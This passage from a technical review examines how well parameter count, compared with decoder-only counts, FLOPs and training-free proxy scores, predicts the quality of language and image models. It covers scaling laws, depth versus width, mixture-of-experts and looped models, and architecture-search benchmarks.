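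Some of the models save weights by giving rare words shorter embedding vectors, and a setting called k controls how much shorter. Javaheripi and colleagues point to models that differ only in k. Their total parameter counts are far apart, but their perplexities are almost the same, probably because most rows of the embedding table belong to rare words, which seldom occur in the test text. VGG-16's fully connected layers similarly add many parameters but little accuracy.

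A transformer language model uses each decoder weight once per token, so its decoder parameter count roughly measures the multiply-adds per token. Ranking these models by decoder parameters is therefore close to ranking them by FLOPs.

In Fahim and Karim's results, loss also correlates more strongly with decoder parameter count than with total parameter count. They trained 18 small models, with 27 to 609 million total parameters, on the same 6.4 billion tokens. The Spearman correlation with loss, calculated from their published table, is 0.92 for total parameters and 0.97 for decoder parameters.

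### Scaling laws and the range of sizes

Scaling laws explain much of this. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a transformer language model falls as a power of its parameter count, N. Fahim and Karim restate the result as loss proportional to N^−0.076 when other factors don't limit the model, so doubling the parameter count lowers the loss by about 5%. Since loss always falls as N grows, parameter count would rank the models perfectly if nothing else affected their loss.

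The wide range of sizes in the sample also raises the correlation. The GPT-2 search space runs from about 0.26 million decoder weights (2 layers of width 128) to about 200 million (16 layers of width 1,024), nearly 800 times as many. Under Kaplan's exponent, loss would fall by about 40% from the smallest model to the largest.

Across Fahim and Karim's 18 small models, loss fell from 4.33 for the smallest decoder to 3.05 for the largest, a difference of 1.28. Four pairs of these models have equal decoder parameter counts but different shapes, and the losses within these pairs differ by 0.001, 0.035, 0.094 and 0.136. The drop from smallest to largest is about ten times the biggest of these differences, which is enough to give a correlation near 1.

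The results differ when the models are close in size. Fahim and Karim also trained 12 larger models, in groups of about 1, 3 and 7 billion weights. The correlations below use the total parameter counts in their table.

| Models | Range of total parameters | Spearman correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 27 million to 6.9 billion | 0.97 |
| Five near 1 billion | 1.08 to 1.21 billion | −0.50 |
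| Five near 3 billion | 2.96 to 3.23 billion | 0.70 |

Five models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but neither group's correlation is close to the 0.97 for the whole range. The larger models were also trained on more text, up to 140 billion tokens, which strengthens the overall correlation.

When Javaheripi and colleagues compared only the best of the 200 models, using various top-percentage cutoffs, decoder parameter count generally ranked them more accurately than total parameter count did. They also sorted the 1,200 searched models into four bins by decoder parameter count, and the count still ranked models accurately within each bin. But with only four bins, models in the same bin probably still differ in size by much more than 10%.

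In a test closer to practical model selection, Javaheripi and colleagues used decoder parameter count to pick a model for each running time, then compared the picks with the models that performed best after full training. Perplexity differed by 0.6% on average.

### Depth and width at equal size

Javaheripi and colleagues also held the decoder parameter count fixed and varied the shape. Their GPT-2 models ranged from 2 layers with a width of 1,256 to 100 layers with a width of 112. At a given count, every model's perplexity was within 12.8% of the median. Transformer-XL models, which covered a narrower range of shapes, were within 7%. They describe this variation as low, which it is compared with the effect of an 800-fold range of sizes. But a 12.8% difference in perplexity is a 0.12 difference in loss. At a loss of about 3.5, Kaplan's exponent implies that a model would need over 50% more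 weights to make up for it.

The largest deviations came from extreme shapes. For GPT-2, perplexity rose only when the width in channels was close to the number of layers. Shape affected running time and peak memory more than perplexity. Models with the same decoder parameter count differed by up to 2.8 times in running time and 5.5 times in peak memory. On one GPU, the search used these differences to find a model that matched the perplexity of a 16-layer Transformer-XL but ran 2.5 times faster and used half the memory.

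Fahim and Karim tested shape in much larger models:

| Layers | Width | Total parameters (billions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 1.21 | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1.11 | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1.08 | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 1.14 | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1.11 | 2.978 |
| 16 | 3,840 | 3.23 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 3.03 | 2.534 |
| 40 | 2,432 | 3.09 | 2.519 |
| 56 | 2,176 | 3.03 | 2.585 |
| 72 | 1,792 | 2.96 | 2.681 |
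| 32 | 4,096 | 6.86 | 2.298 |
| 64 | 2,816 | 6.38 | 2.417 |

Near 1 billion weights, the models with 12, 24 and 48 layers have almost the same loss, and the models with 64 and 80 layers are clearly worse. The pattern near 3 billion is similar. Near 7 billion, the 64-layer model's loss is 0.119 higher than the 32-layer model's. The 64-layer model has 7% fewer weights, but by Kaplan's exponent, that accounts for only about 0.013 of the gap.

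Fahim and Karim think that very deep models train badly because the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, shrinks as it passes back from the output to the early layers. They measured this shrinkage and proposed that depth should not exceed about 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. They therefore suggest that GPT-3, with 96 layers, may be about four times too deep.

Fahim and Karim's own larger models don't support that rule. It limits the best model in each group to about 18, 19 and 20 layers, but those models have 24, 40 and 32. They also trained each model only once and left out known techniques for stabilising deep networks. Javaheripi and colleagues, who saw perplexity rise in Transformer-XL models with more than 40 layers, expected such techniques to reduce the problem. How much great depth hurts performance may therefore depend partly on how the models are trained.

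Too few layers can also hurt performance. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer model that has the same FLOPs and the same number of decoder parameters (1.01 billion). The deeper model was consistently better. This fits Fahim and Karim's results, in which 36 layers would be among the good depths at that size and 9 would be below the range they tested. However, the comparison covers only two models.

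*HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela et al., 2024) estimated the effects of depth and width from 10,000 GPT-2 variants in each of several search spaces, fitting perplexity as a product of powers of the number of layers, the width and other settings. The decoder count is proportional to DW², so if only that count mattered, the exponent for width would be twice the exponent for depth, and the last two columns below would be equal.

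| Search space | Layers | Depth exponent | Half the width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-S | 10–12 | −0.226 | −0.186 |
| GPT-M | 22–24 | −0.104 | −0.172 |
| GPT-L | 34–36 | −0.073 | −0.155 |

In the smallest models, a weight added through width lowers perplexity roughly as much as one added through depth. In the largest, it lowers perplexity about twice as much. This agrees with Fahim and Karim's finding that extra depth stops helping, but the evidence is indirect. Sukthanker and colleagues took each variant's weights from one large shared model instead of training the variants separately. Javaheripi and colleagues avoided this method because it may not preserve the ranking of separately trained models. The number of layers also varied very little within each search space.

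Other work does not settle the best balance of depth and width. *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey, reports that models of equal size perform about equally well across a broad range of depths. It adds that most large language models have 40 to 80 layers and grow mainly through width. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory cannot yet separate the gains due to width and depth from those due to total size.

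The best shape may also depend on the task. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) studies decoder-only transformers that plan delivery routes. A 42-layer model with a width of 128 and 9.0 million parameters beat two models with a width of 512, one with 6 layers and 21.0 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 41.5 million. A power law in parameter count alone had a prediction error of about 34%, and fitting depth and width separately brought it below 10%.

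*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examines effective depth, roughly how many of a model's layers contribute substantially to the output. The effective share of layers stayed about the same as models grew, and it didn't rise on harder tasks or in models trained to reason at length. If the share is constant, effective depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, so ranking models by effective depth would give much the same order as ranking them by layer count.

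### Training-free scores against parameter count

Javaheripi and colleagues tested seven training-free scores, most of them from work on image networks, on their 200 Transformer-XL models. All seven had correlations above 0.8, but none beat the decoder parameter count.

Two later scores do slightly better. *LPZero* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a program to search about 24,000 candidate formulas for the one that best ranked trained models. *ZeroLM* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) built a score from the sizes of the untrained weights, with separate terms for the attention and feed-forward steps. Both papers used the 200 GPT-2 models from Javaheripi and colleagues and 500 small BERT-style models that Serianni and Kalita (2023) trained for *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*. The table gives Kendall's τ.

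| Predictor | 200 GPT-2 models | 500 BERT-style models |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.582 | 0.454 |
| Decoder parameters | 0.847 | – |
| LPZero score | 0.886 | 0.511 |
| ZeroLM score | 0.871 | 0.532 |

The decoder parameter count puts 7.7% of GPT-2 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.7% for the LPZero score. That is a small gain, given that Dong and colleagues selected the LPZero formula for its ability to rank trained models. The formula may also transfer poorly. Its Spearman correlation on the BERT-style models fell from 0.748 to 0.187 when Chen and colleagues computed the score on different text. Chen and colleagues' own score has a weight that balances attention against feed-forward terms, and they can set this weight using models whose performance they already know.

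The two teams also report different results for older scores on the same 200 GPT-2 models. For SNIP, which estimates how much removing each weight would change the loss, Dong and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.970 and Chen and colleagues report 0.779. Differences in implementation can therefore matter much more than the 0.013 by which the LPZero score beats decoder parameter count.

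Parameter count is a weaker predictor for Serianni and Kalita's BERT-style models, with a τ of about 0.45, though the best training-free score they tested reached only 0.27. Their models have only 2 or 4 layers, and some layers replace attention with a convolution or a fixed mathematical transform. They also judged the models by their scores on language-understanding tasks instead of perplexity. Javaheripi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.96 for BERT models that all used ordinary attention. Decoder parameter count probably works so well on GPT-2 partly because every layer in that search space has the same kind of parts.

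Wang (2025) combined the two approaches in *W-PCA Based Gradient-Free Proxy for Efficient Search of Lightweight Language Models*. Wang fed text through each untrained model and counted how many independent directions account for nearly all the variation in each feed-forward layer. The sum of these counts over the layers gave a τ of 0.466 on the same BERT-style models, and multiplying the sum by the parameter count raised τ to 0.526. Deeper and wider models can have more such directions, so the sum probably partly reflects model size.

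### Limited data and different model families

A larger model does better only if it has enough training text, so a ranking by parameter count can reverse when data is scarce. Javaheripi and colleagues also analysed an existing collection of 2,000 translation models, in which the larger models did worse on Somali to English and Swahili to English. They suggest that these language pairs had too little training data.

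The link is also looser between models from different developers, who use different data and training methods. It is weaker still for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because their total and active parameter counts differ. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) compares 17 language models on 236 questions about literature and linguistics, graded by humans. Parameter count and average score had a Spearman correlation of 0.68, but this includes estimated sizes for the proprietary models. Among the 14 models with published sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

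## Mixture-of-experts and looped language models, where parameters and compute separate

In the language models discussed so far, the decoder parameter count also roughly measures the compute per token. But a mixture-of-experts model stores many more weights than it uses on any one token, and a looped model uses the same weights several times on every token. Researchers can use these designs to vary stored weights and compute separately and see whether accuracy follows the weights or the compute.

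### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward step of a transformer layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. A layer with eight experts of 10 million weights each, two of them active, stores 80 million weights and uses 20 million per token. A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores. Its active parameters are the weights it uses on one token, which are those of the chosen experts and of parts such as attention that every token passes through.

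Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give both counts for a model that has E experts in each layer and uses one per token. With vocabulary V, width W and B layers,

total = 2VW + (4 + 9E)BW²

active = 2VW + 13BW².

A model with 26 layers, a width of 1,664 and a vocabulary of 50,257 has 1.1 billion active parameters. Its total is also 1.1 billion if it has one expert per layer. Using four experts per layer raises the total to 3.0 billion but hardly changes the compute per token.

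A looped model, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, uses more compute per stored weight than an ordinary model. A block of 40 million weights that runs four times needs as much compute as an ordinary block of 160 million.

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, counting multiplications and additions separately, as in all the budgets below. A model with fewer active parameters can therefore train on more text with the same compute budget.

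### Mixture-of-experts models at a fixed training budget

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with different sparsities at fixed compute budgets. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a token doesn't use, which is 75% in the example above. Sparsities ranged from 0 to 98% and budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. They adjusted the number of training tokens to match each budget and tuned the learning rate and several other settings. At every budget, as sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same three trends at five budgets in separate runs, using a different definition of sparsity.

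Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models on one dataset, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. For each number of experts they fitted

loss = m·A^(−μ) + n·T^(−ν) + 1.36,

where A is the number of active parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and m, μ, n and ν change smoothly with the number of experts. On 30 held-out runs the typical error was about 0.004. The table gives the best model for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. The total counts and losses are calculated from the published formulas, and the last row goes beyond the sizes that Ludziejewski and colleagues trained.

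| Experts per layer | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 2.53 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 12 | 24.9 | 2.47 |

Ranking these models by total parameters gives the correct order, while ranking them by active parameters reverses it. Most of the gain comes from the extra training text. From the first row to the last, the training-text term falls from 0.59 to 0.41, while the model-size term rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.70.

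The ranking can change when memory limits how many weights a model can store. The next table shows the best number of experts for three amounts of GPU memory, according to the same fitted law.

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When memory is limited and training compute is plentiful, the best model has one expert, which makes it a dense model. It already trains on plenty of text, so using all its weights on every token helps more than training on more tokens.

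Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern. For a fixed total, the best sparsity rose with the size of the model and generally fell as the budget grew. Below about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most budgets. (A summary list in their paper gives the budget effect the other way round, but their detailed analysis supports a fall.) Their fitted law shows why. With N total parameters, T training tokens and sparsity S, it is

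loss = 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/T^0.395 + 0.460·(1 − S)^0.167 + 17.26/((1 − S)^0.160·N^0.160) + 0.94.

The fourth term depends on (1 − S)N, which is roughly the number of active parameters, so the law includes both counts. For 1 billion total parameters and a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, the law predicts a loss of 2.60 for a dense model and 2.44 for a model with 90% sparsity. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the dense model has the slightly lower predicted loss, 2.30 compared with 2.32. These figures are rough. The law explains 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68% in held-out runs at 98% sparsity.

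*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments, reports that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total parameter count grows.

Ludziejewski and colleagues also compared three models with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute. One was dense, and the other two had two and four experts, with only 709 and 426 million active parameters. The models with experts reached a lower loss than the dense model when the budget was large enough to take the dense model past its most efficient number of training tokens. They also use 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token at inference. Because all three models have the same total parameters and training FLOPs, neither measure can predict the difference in loss in this range.

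Both teams measure compute in FLOPs, which leaves out memory use and communication between chips. Abnar and colleagues note that both of these could rise with sparsity.

### Looped models at equal compute and at equal size

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held compute per token almost constant and varied the number of distinct weights. Every model runs 20 layers per token. The first two and last two layers run once. The middle 16 are either all different, or a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that runs 2, 4 or 8 times respectively. At the same width, the looped models have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many weights as the model without repeated layers. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models on the same text with the same recipe, at six budgets.

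To measure the value of a repeated pass, they replaced the parameter count in a scaling law with an effective count,

N_once + r^φ·N_rec,

where N_once is the number of weights that run once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers. If φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes make a block worth about 1.9 times its stored weights. One looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion. Stored weights therefore understate this model's quality, and compute overstates it.

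At equal training compute, the looped models had a higher loss than the ordinary ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. The result depends on the design, though. Richer connections between passes raised φ to 0.65, and a common shortcut that trains only the later passes lowered it to 0.38. Schwethelm and colleagues did not add the richer connections to the ordinary model, which might also have improved with them.

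Looped models do better in comparisons that hold the number of stored weights equal instead of compute. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary transformers of the same size on the same amount of text.

| Stored weights | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped | Core score, ordinary | Core score, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
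| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.5 | 28.4 |

The looped models run their middle third of layers eight times, so they perform about 3.3 times as many layer computations per token. Prairie and colleagues also compared models with the same number of weights and the same training FLOPs, so models with more passes trained on fewer tokens. With 140 million weights and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the model without loops scored 7.9 on Core and the looped model 7.6. At 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the looped model scored 16.2 and the model without loops 15.0. The best number of passes rose from 2 to 10 over this range. As with mixture-of-experts models under a memory limit, when the number of stored weights is fixed, a larger training budget makes it better to use more compute per token.

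### How the cost measure changes the ranking

Dehghani and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with the looped Universal Transformer and the mixture-of-experts Switch Transformer. The models' ranking reversed when the efficiency measure changed.

Prairie and colleagues' looped model has 770 million weights, 41% fewer than the ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. It scores about as well on Core but needs about twice the compute per token. The mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts in the first table stores about seven times as many weights as the dense model but uses 2.5 times less compute per token. Reporting only one of these measures can make either design look efficient or wasteful.

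### Ouro and the Tiny Recursive Model

The best-known recent looped language models are the two Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run their whole stack of layers four times. Zhu and colleagues compared them with larger dense models, including two from the Qwen3 family. The table shows the scores as percentages.

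| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

The Ouro models perform nearly as well as models about three times their size, and far better in competition mathematics. They do not save compute, because four passes through 1.4 billion weights take about as much as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than Qwen3 4B needs.

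The comparison doesn't control for training data either. Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Mathematics, code and question-and-answer text made up a large share of the data in Ouro's later training stages, which may explain part of its lead on MATH500.

Zhu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on smaller models, with up to about 1.4 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens each. They compared looped models with ordinary ones that had a separate layer for each pass, so both used equal compute but the ordinary models had more weights. Averaged across six benchmarks, the ordinary models scored 1.5 to 2.3 points higher when the looped models made two passes and 2.5 to 3.9 points higher when they made four. This agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues' results.

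The number of passes also changes the score of a single trained model. Ouro 1.4B scores 41.2% on MMLU after one pass, 60.4% after two and 67.5% after four, the number used in training. After eight passes the score falls to 64.5%. Prairie and colleagues likewise saw gains level off near the number of passes used in training. The score after one pass is probably low partly because the model learned to give its best answer after four.

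*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer recursive network with 7 million parameters. The model solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It scored higher than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

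*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains that the network keeps two internal states. It updates the first state several times using the puzzle and the second state, then updates the second using the first, and repeats the cycle. It uses the same weights for both updates. An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two separate networks with 27 million weights in total and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, lower than the smaller network.

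This is strong evidence that parameter count doesn't predict how well different kinds of network solve puzzles. We can't conclude much from it about language models in general, because the Tiny Recursive Model was trained specifically for such puzzles, while the language models are general-purpose and also store a lot of knowledge.

### Factual recall and reasoning

One explanation for these results is that stored weights determine how many facts a model can recall, while compute determines how well it can reason with them.

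Zhu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with five attributes such as birth date and employer, and measured how much of the information the models memorised. Models with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Each person's attributes carry about 48 bits, so at that rate a model with 10 million parameters holds the attributes of roughly 420,000 people, however many times it loops.

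To test reasoning, Zhu and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions that need few stored facts but many steps, and required them to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The table shows accuracy on two lengths of expression.

| Model | Layers run per example | 10 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 12 | 93.6% | 34.8% |
| 3 layers, one pass | 3 | 75.4% | 11.0% |
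| 3 layers, four passes | 12 | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, two passes | 12 | 93.4% | 35.1% |

On the longer expressions, the 3-layer looped model was far more accurate than the 12-layer model, though it used the same compute and stored only a quarter as many layers. A 6-layer model with two passes was no better than the 12-layer model. Zhu and colleagues report the best of three runs for each model, which makes small differences unreliable, but the 3-layer model's 57-point lead is too large for that to matter much.

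*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared looping a four-layer block up to 12 times with adding separate layers in language models. On simple reasoning tasks, adding loops had 1.19 times the effect of adding separate layers. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) reports gains from looping on tasks where a model must combine calls to several software tools. Its tests include the released Ouro models.

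Unlike looped models, mixture-of-experts models have many stored weights and little compute per token. Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss but different sparsity. Sparsity made little difference on tests of world knowledge and language understanding, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models have too little compute per token for this task, but say the idea needs further testing. They also cite earlier work in which adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters.

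Zhu and colleagues' breakdown of MMLU gains by subject fits the explanation less well. Between one pass and four, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% in global facts. However, it also rose from 42% to 73% in world religions and from 44% to 82% in high-school geography, which both depend heavily on facts, and only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra.

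Schwethelm and colleagues also estimated φ by type of task. For factual knowledge, φ was below 1 but higher than the 0.46 they found for loss, whereas it should be near 0 if recall depended only on stored weights. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, they found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models at equal compute, and they regard the question as unresolved.

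Good evidence links the number of stored weights to recall in small models memorising artificial facts. Compute is clearly linked to reasoning in artificial tasks, but this link hasn't yet appeared consistently in language models trained at equal compute.

### Accuracy per parameter over time

Newer language models often match older ones with fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as capability density. It fits a curve relating size to benchmark score for a set of reference models. Another model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, and its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. For example, a model with 3 billion parameters that scores like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among recent open models, density doubled about every three months.

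Density reflects everything that differs between a model and the reference models, including the amount and quality of the training text. These differences can have a large effect on accuracy, even between models of the same size. Among the dense models that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, Gemma3 4B trained on 4 trillion tokens and scored 58.4% on MMLU and 34.8% on the programming test HumanEval, while Qwen3 4B trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored 73.2% and 77.4%.

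Across the eight dense models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in that comparison, the Spearman correlation with the MMLU score is 0.59 for parameter count and 0.90 for the number of training tokens. With eight models from three developers, it isn't possible to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of its quality or other features of the recipes, but parameter count was clearly not the main difference. Newer models may also score higher because their training text includes benchmark questions or similar material.

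Density also depends on which parameter count is used. A mixture-of-experts model's density is much higher when it is calculated from active parameters than from total parameters. A looped model such as Ouro has a high density because its weights are counted once, although the model uses them four times on every token.

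## Architecture search benchmarks: parameter count against training-free scores

A tabular benchmark lists the accuracy of every network in a search space, all trained with one recipe, so anyone can test a predictor of accuracy on thousands of networks without training any. Researchers built most of these benchmarks for architecture search and use them to compare parameter count with training-free scores, which are accuracy proxies computed from an untrained network.

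### The benchmarks

| Search space | What varies | Networks | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Operations in a repeated cell | 15,625 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet16-120 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | Operations and connections in a repeated cell | 423,624 | CIFAR-10 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 (cell space) | Operations in a repeated cell | 4,096 | Seven image tasks |
| NATS-Bench size space | Layer widths | 32,768 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet16-120 |
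| DARTS space | Operations and connections in two kinds of cell | About 10¹⁸ | CIFAR-10 |

ImageNet16-120 is a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. A cell is a small group of layers that repeats throughout the network. A NAS-Bench-201 cell has six connections, each of which can be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 networks, but many are equivalent and only 6,466 are distinct. In the NATS-Bench size space, all networks have the same cell and differ only in width.

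The DARTS space is too large for a complete table of results, so researchers use NAS-Bench-301, a statistical model fitted to a sample of trained networks, to predict accuracy.

Within each benchmark, all the networks have the same training recipe, but their parameter counts and FLOPs vary. In NAS-Bench-201, parameter count depends only on the number of 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions in the cell, so it takes just 28 values, and 2,430 networks share one of them. Parameter count can't rank networks that share the same value.

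### How the scores work

**Synflow** multiplies each weight by its effect on the output and adds up the results. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. Feed in an image made entirely of ones and add up the network's outputs to get a total, R.
3. Multiply each weight θ by the derivative of R with respect to that weight, and sum over all weights: Synflow = Σ θ·∂R/∂θ.

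For a network of plain linear layers, R is the sum, over every path from an input to an output, of the product of the weights on that path. Each path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so the terms from any one layer add up to R, and the score for a network with D layers is D × R.

Wider layers create more paths. For example, a network with 3 inputs, 4 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, in which every weight is 0.5, has 24 paths. Each contributes 0.25, so R is 6 and the score is 12. Doubling the hidden neurons to 8 doubles the number of weights from 20 to 40 and the score from 12 to 24. In practice, wider layers usually start with smaller weights, which weakens this growth but doesn't remove it.

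*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by other researchers that adding a fully connected layer also raises Synflow. This is why researchers often call Synflow a smoothed parameter count, but the paper reports only moderate Pearson correlations between the two, 0.57 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.62 on the DARTS space. These may understate how similarly the two rank networks, because Synflow multiplies weights across layers and its values are far from linear in network size.

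**NASWOT** measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. It applies to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given image, and the states of all N units form a binary code for that image. For a batch of images with codes c₁, c₂ and so on, NASWOT builds a matrix with entries

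Kᵢⱼ = N − d(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where d is the number of units whose states differ. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of K. With two images and four units, codes that differ in one unit give a determinant of 4² − 3² = 7 and a score of 1.95. Codes that differ in three units give 4² − 1² = 15 and a score of 2.71. A network that gives two images the same code has a determinant of zero, the worst possible result.

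The NASWOT score also depends on network size. If the number of units doubles and the share that differ between each pair of images stays the same, every entry of K doubles, and the score rises by 0.69 for each image in the batch. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that NASWOT correlates more strongly with parameter count than Synflow does. NASWOT's Pearson correlation with parameter count was 0.74 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.95 on the DARTS space.

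**ZiCo** uses the gradients of an untrained network on several batches of images. The score is

ZiCo = Σ over layers of ln( Σ over the layer's weights of mean|g| / sd|g| ),

where g is a weight's gradient and the mean and standard deviation are over batches. Weights with large gradients that vary little from batch to batch add the most. Every extra weight adds a positive term, so ZiCo also tends to grow with size.

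A fourth score, AZ-NAS, combines four rankings of the networks. Three are based on how signals and gradients pass through the untrained network, and one is based on FLOPs.

### The 2026 comparison

Krishnakumar and colleagues computed 13 predictors, including parameter count and FLOPs, on 28 combinations of search space and task. NASWOT and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations overall, but no predictor did well on every combination.

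Yang and colleagues later re-ran a larger set of scores, including newer ones, for their work on CoRA-NAS. They used all 15,625 networks of NAS-Bench-201 and samples of 3,000 from the other spaces. For the older scores on TransNAS-Bench-101, they reused values that Krishnakumar and colleagues had published. The table gives Spearman correlations with accuracy, averaged over the datasets or tasks in each space.

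| Predictor | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| FLOPs | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| NASWOT | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |
| CoRA-NAS, training-free ranking | 0.927 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
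| CoRA-NAS, with brief training | 0.946 | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.894 |

Parameter count does best on the size space, where only width varies, and beats AZ-NAS there by 0.07. All the networks in that space have the same structure, so a score that measures structure has few differences to measure. On the three spaces that vary operations or connections, parameter count is much weaker, and AZ-NAS beats it by 0.10 to 0.28.

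The correlation between parameter count and accuracy also varies by dataset and task. On the size space it is 0.881 for CIFAR-10 and 0.723 for CIFAR-100. On TransNAS-Bench-101 it is 0.638 for scene recognition, 0.454 for object recognition and 0.439 for a jigsaw task, in which the network must work out how the pieces of an image were shuffled.

Yang and colleagues write that no single training-free score reliably beats parameter count on both kinds of space, but ZiCo appears to be an exception in their results. It is ahead on all four spaces, although its lead on the size space is only 0.017. That lead is probably real, because the correlations on the 3,000-network samples vary by about 0.008 between runs. This supports the survey by Li and colleagues, which describes ZiCo as consistently better than parameter count on several benchmarks. Several of the researchers who wrote the survey also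 developed ZiCo.

Some other scores, including GradSign, T-CET and a version of SWAP, seem to add no information beyond parameter count on NAS-Bench-101. These three have correlations with accuracy of 0.397 or 0.398, almost exactly the same as parameter count's, which suggests that they rank the networks in nearly the same order.

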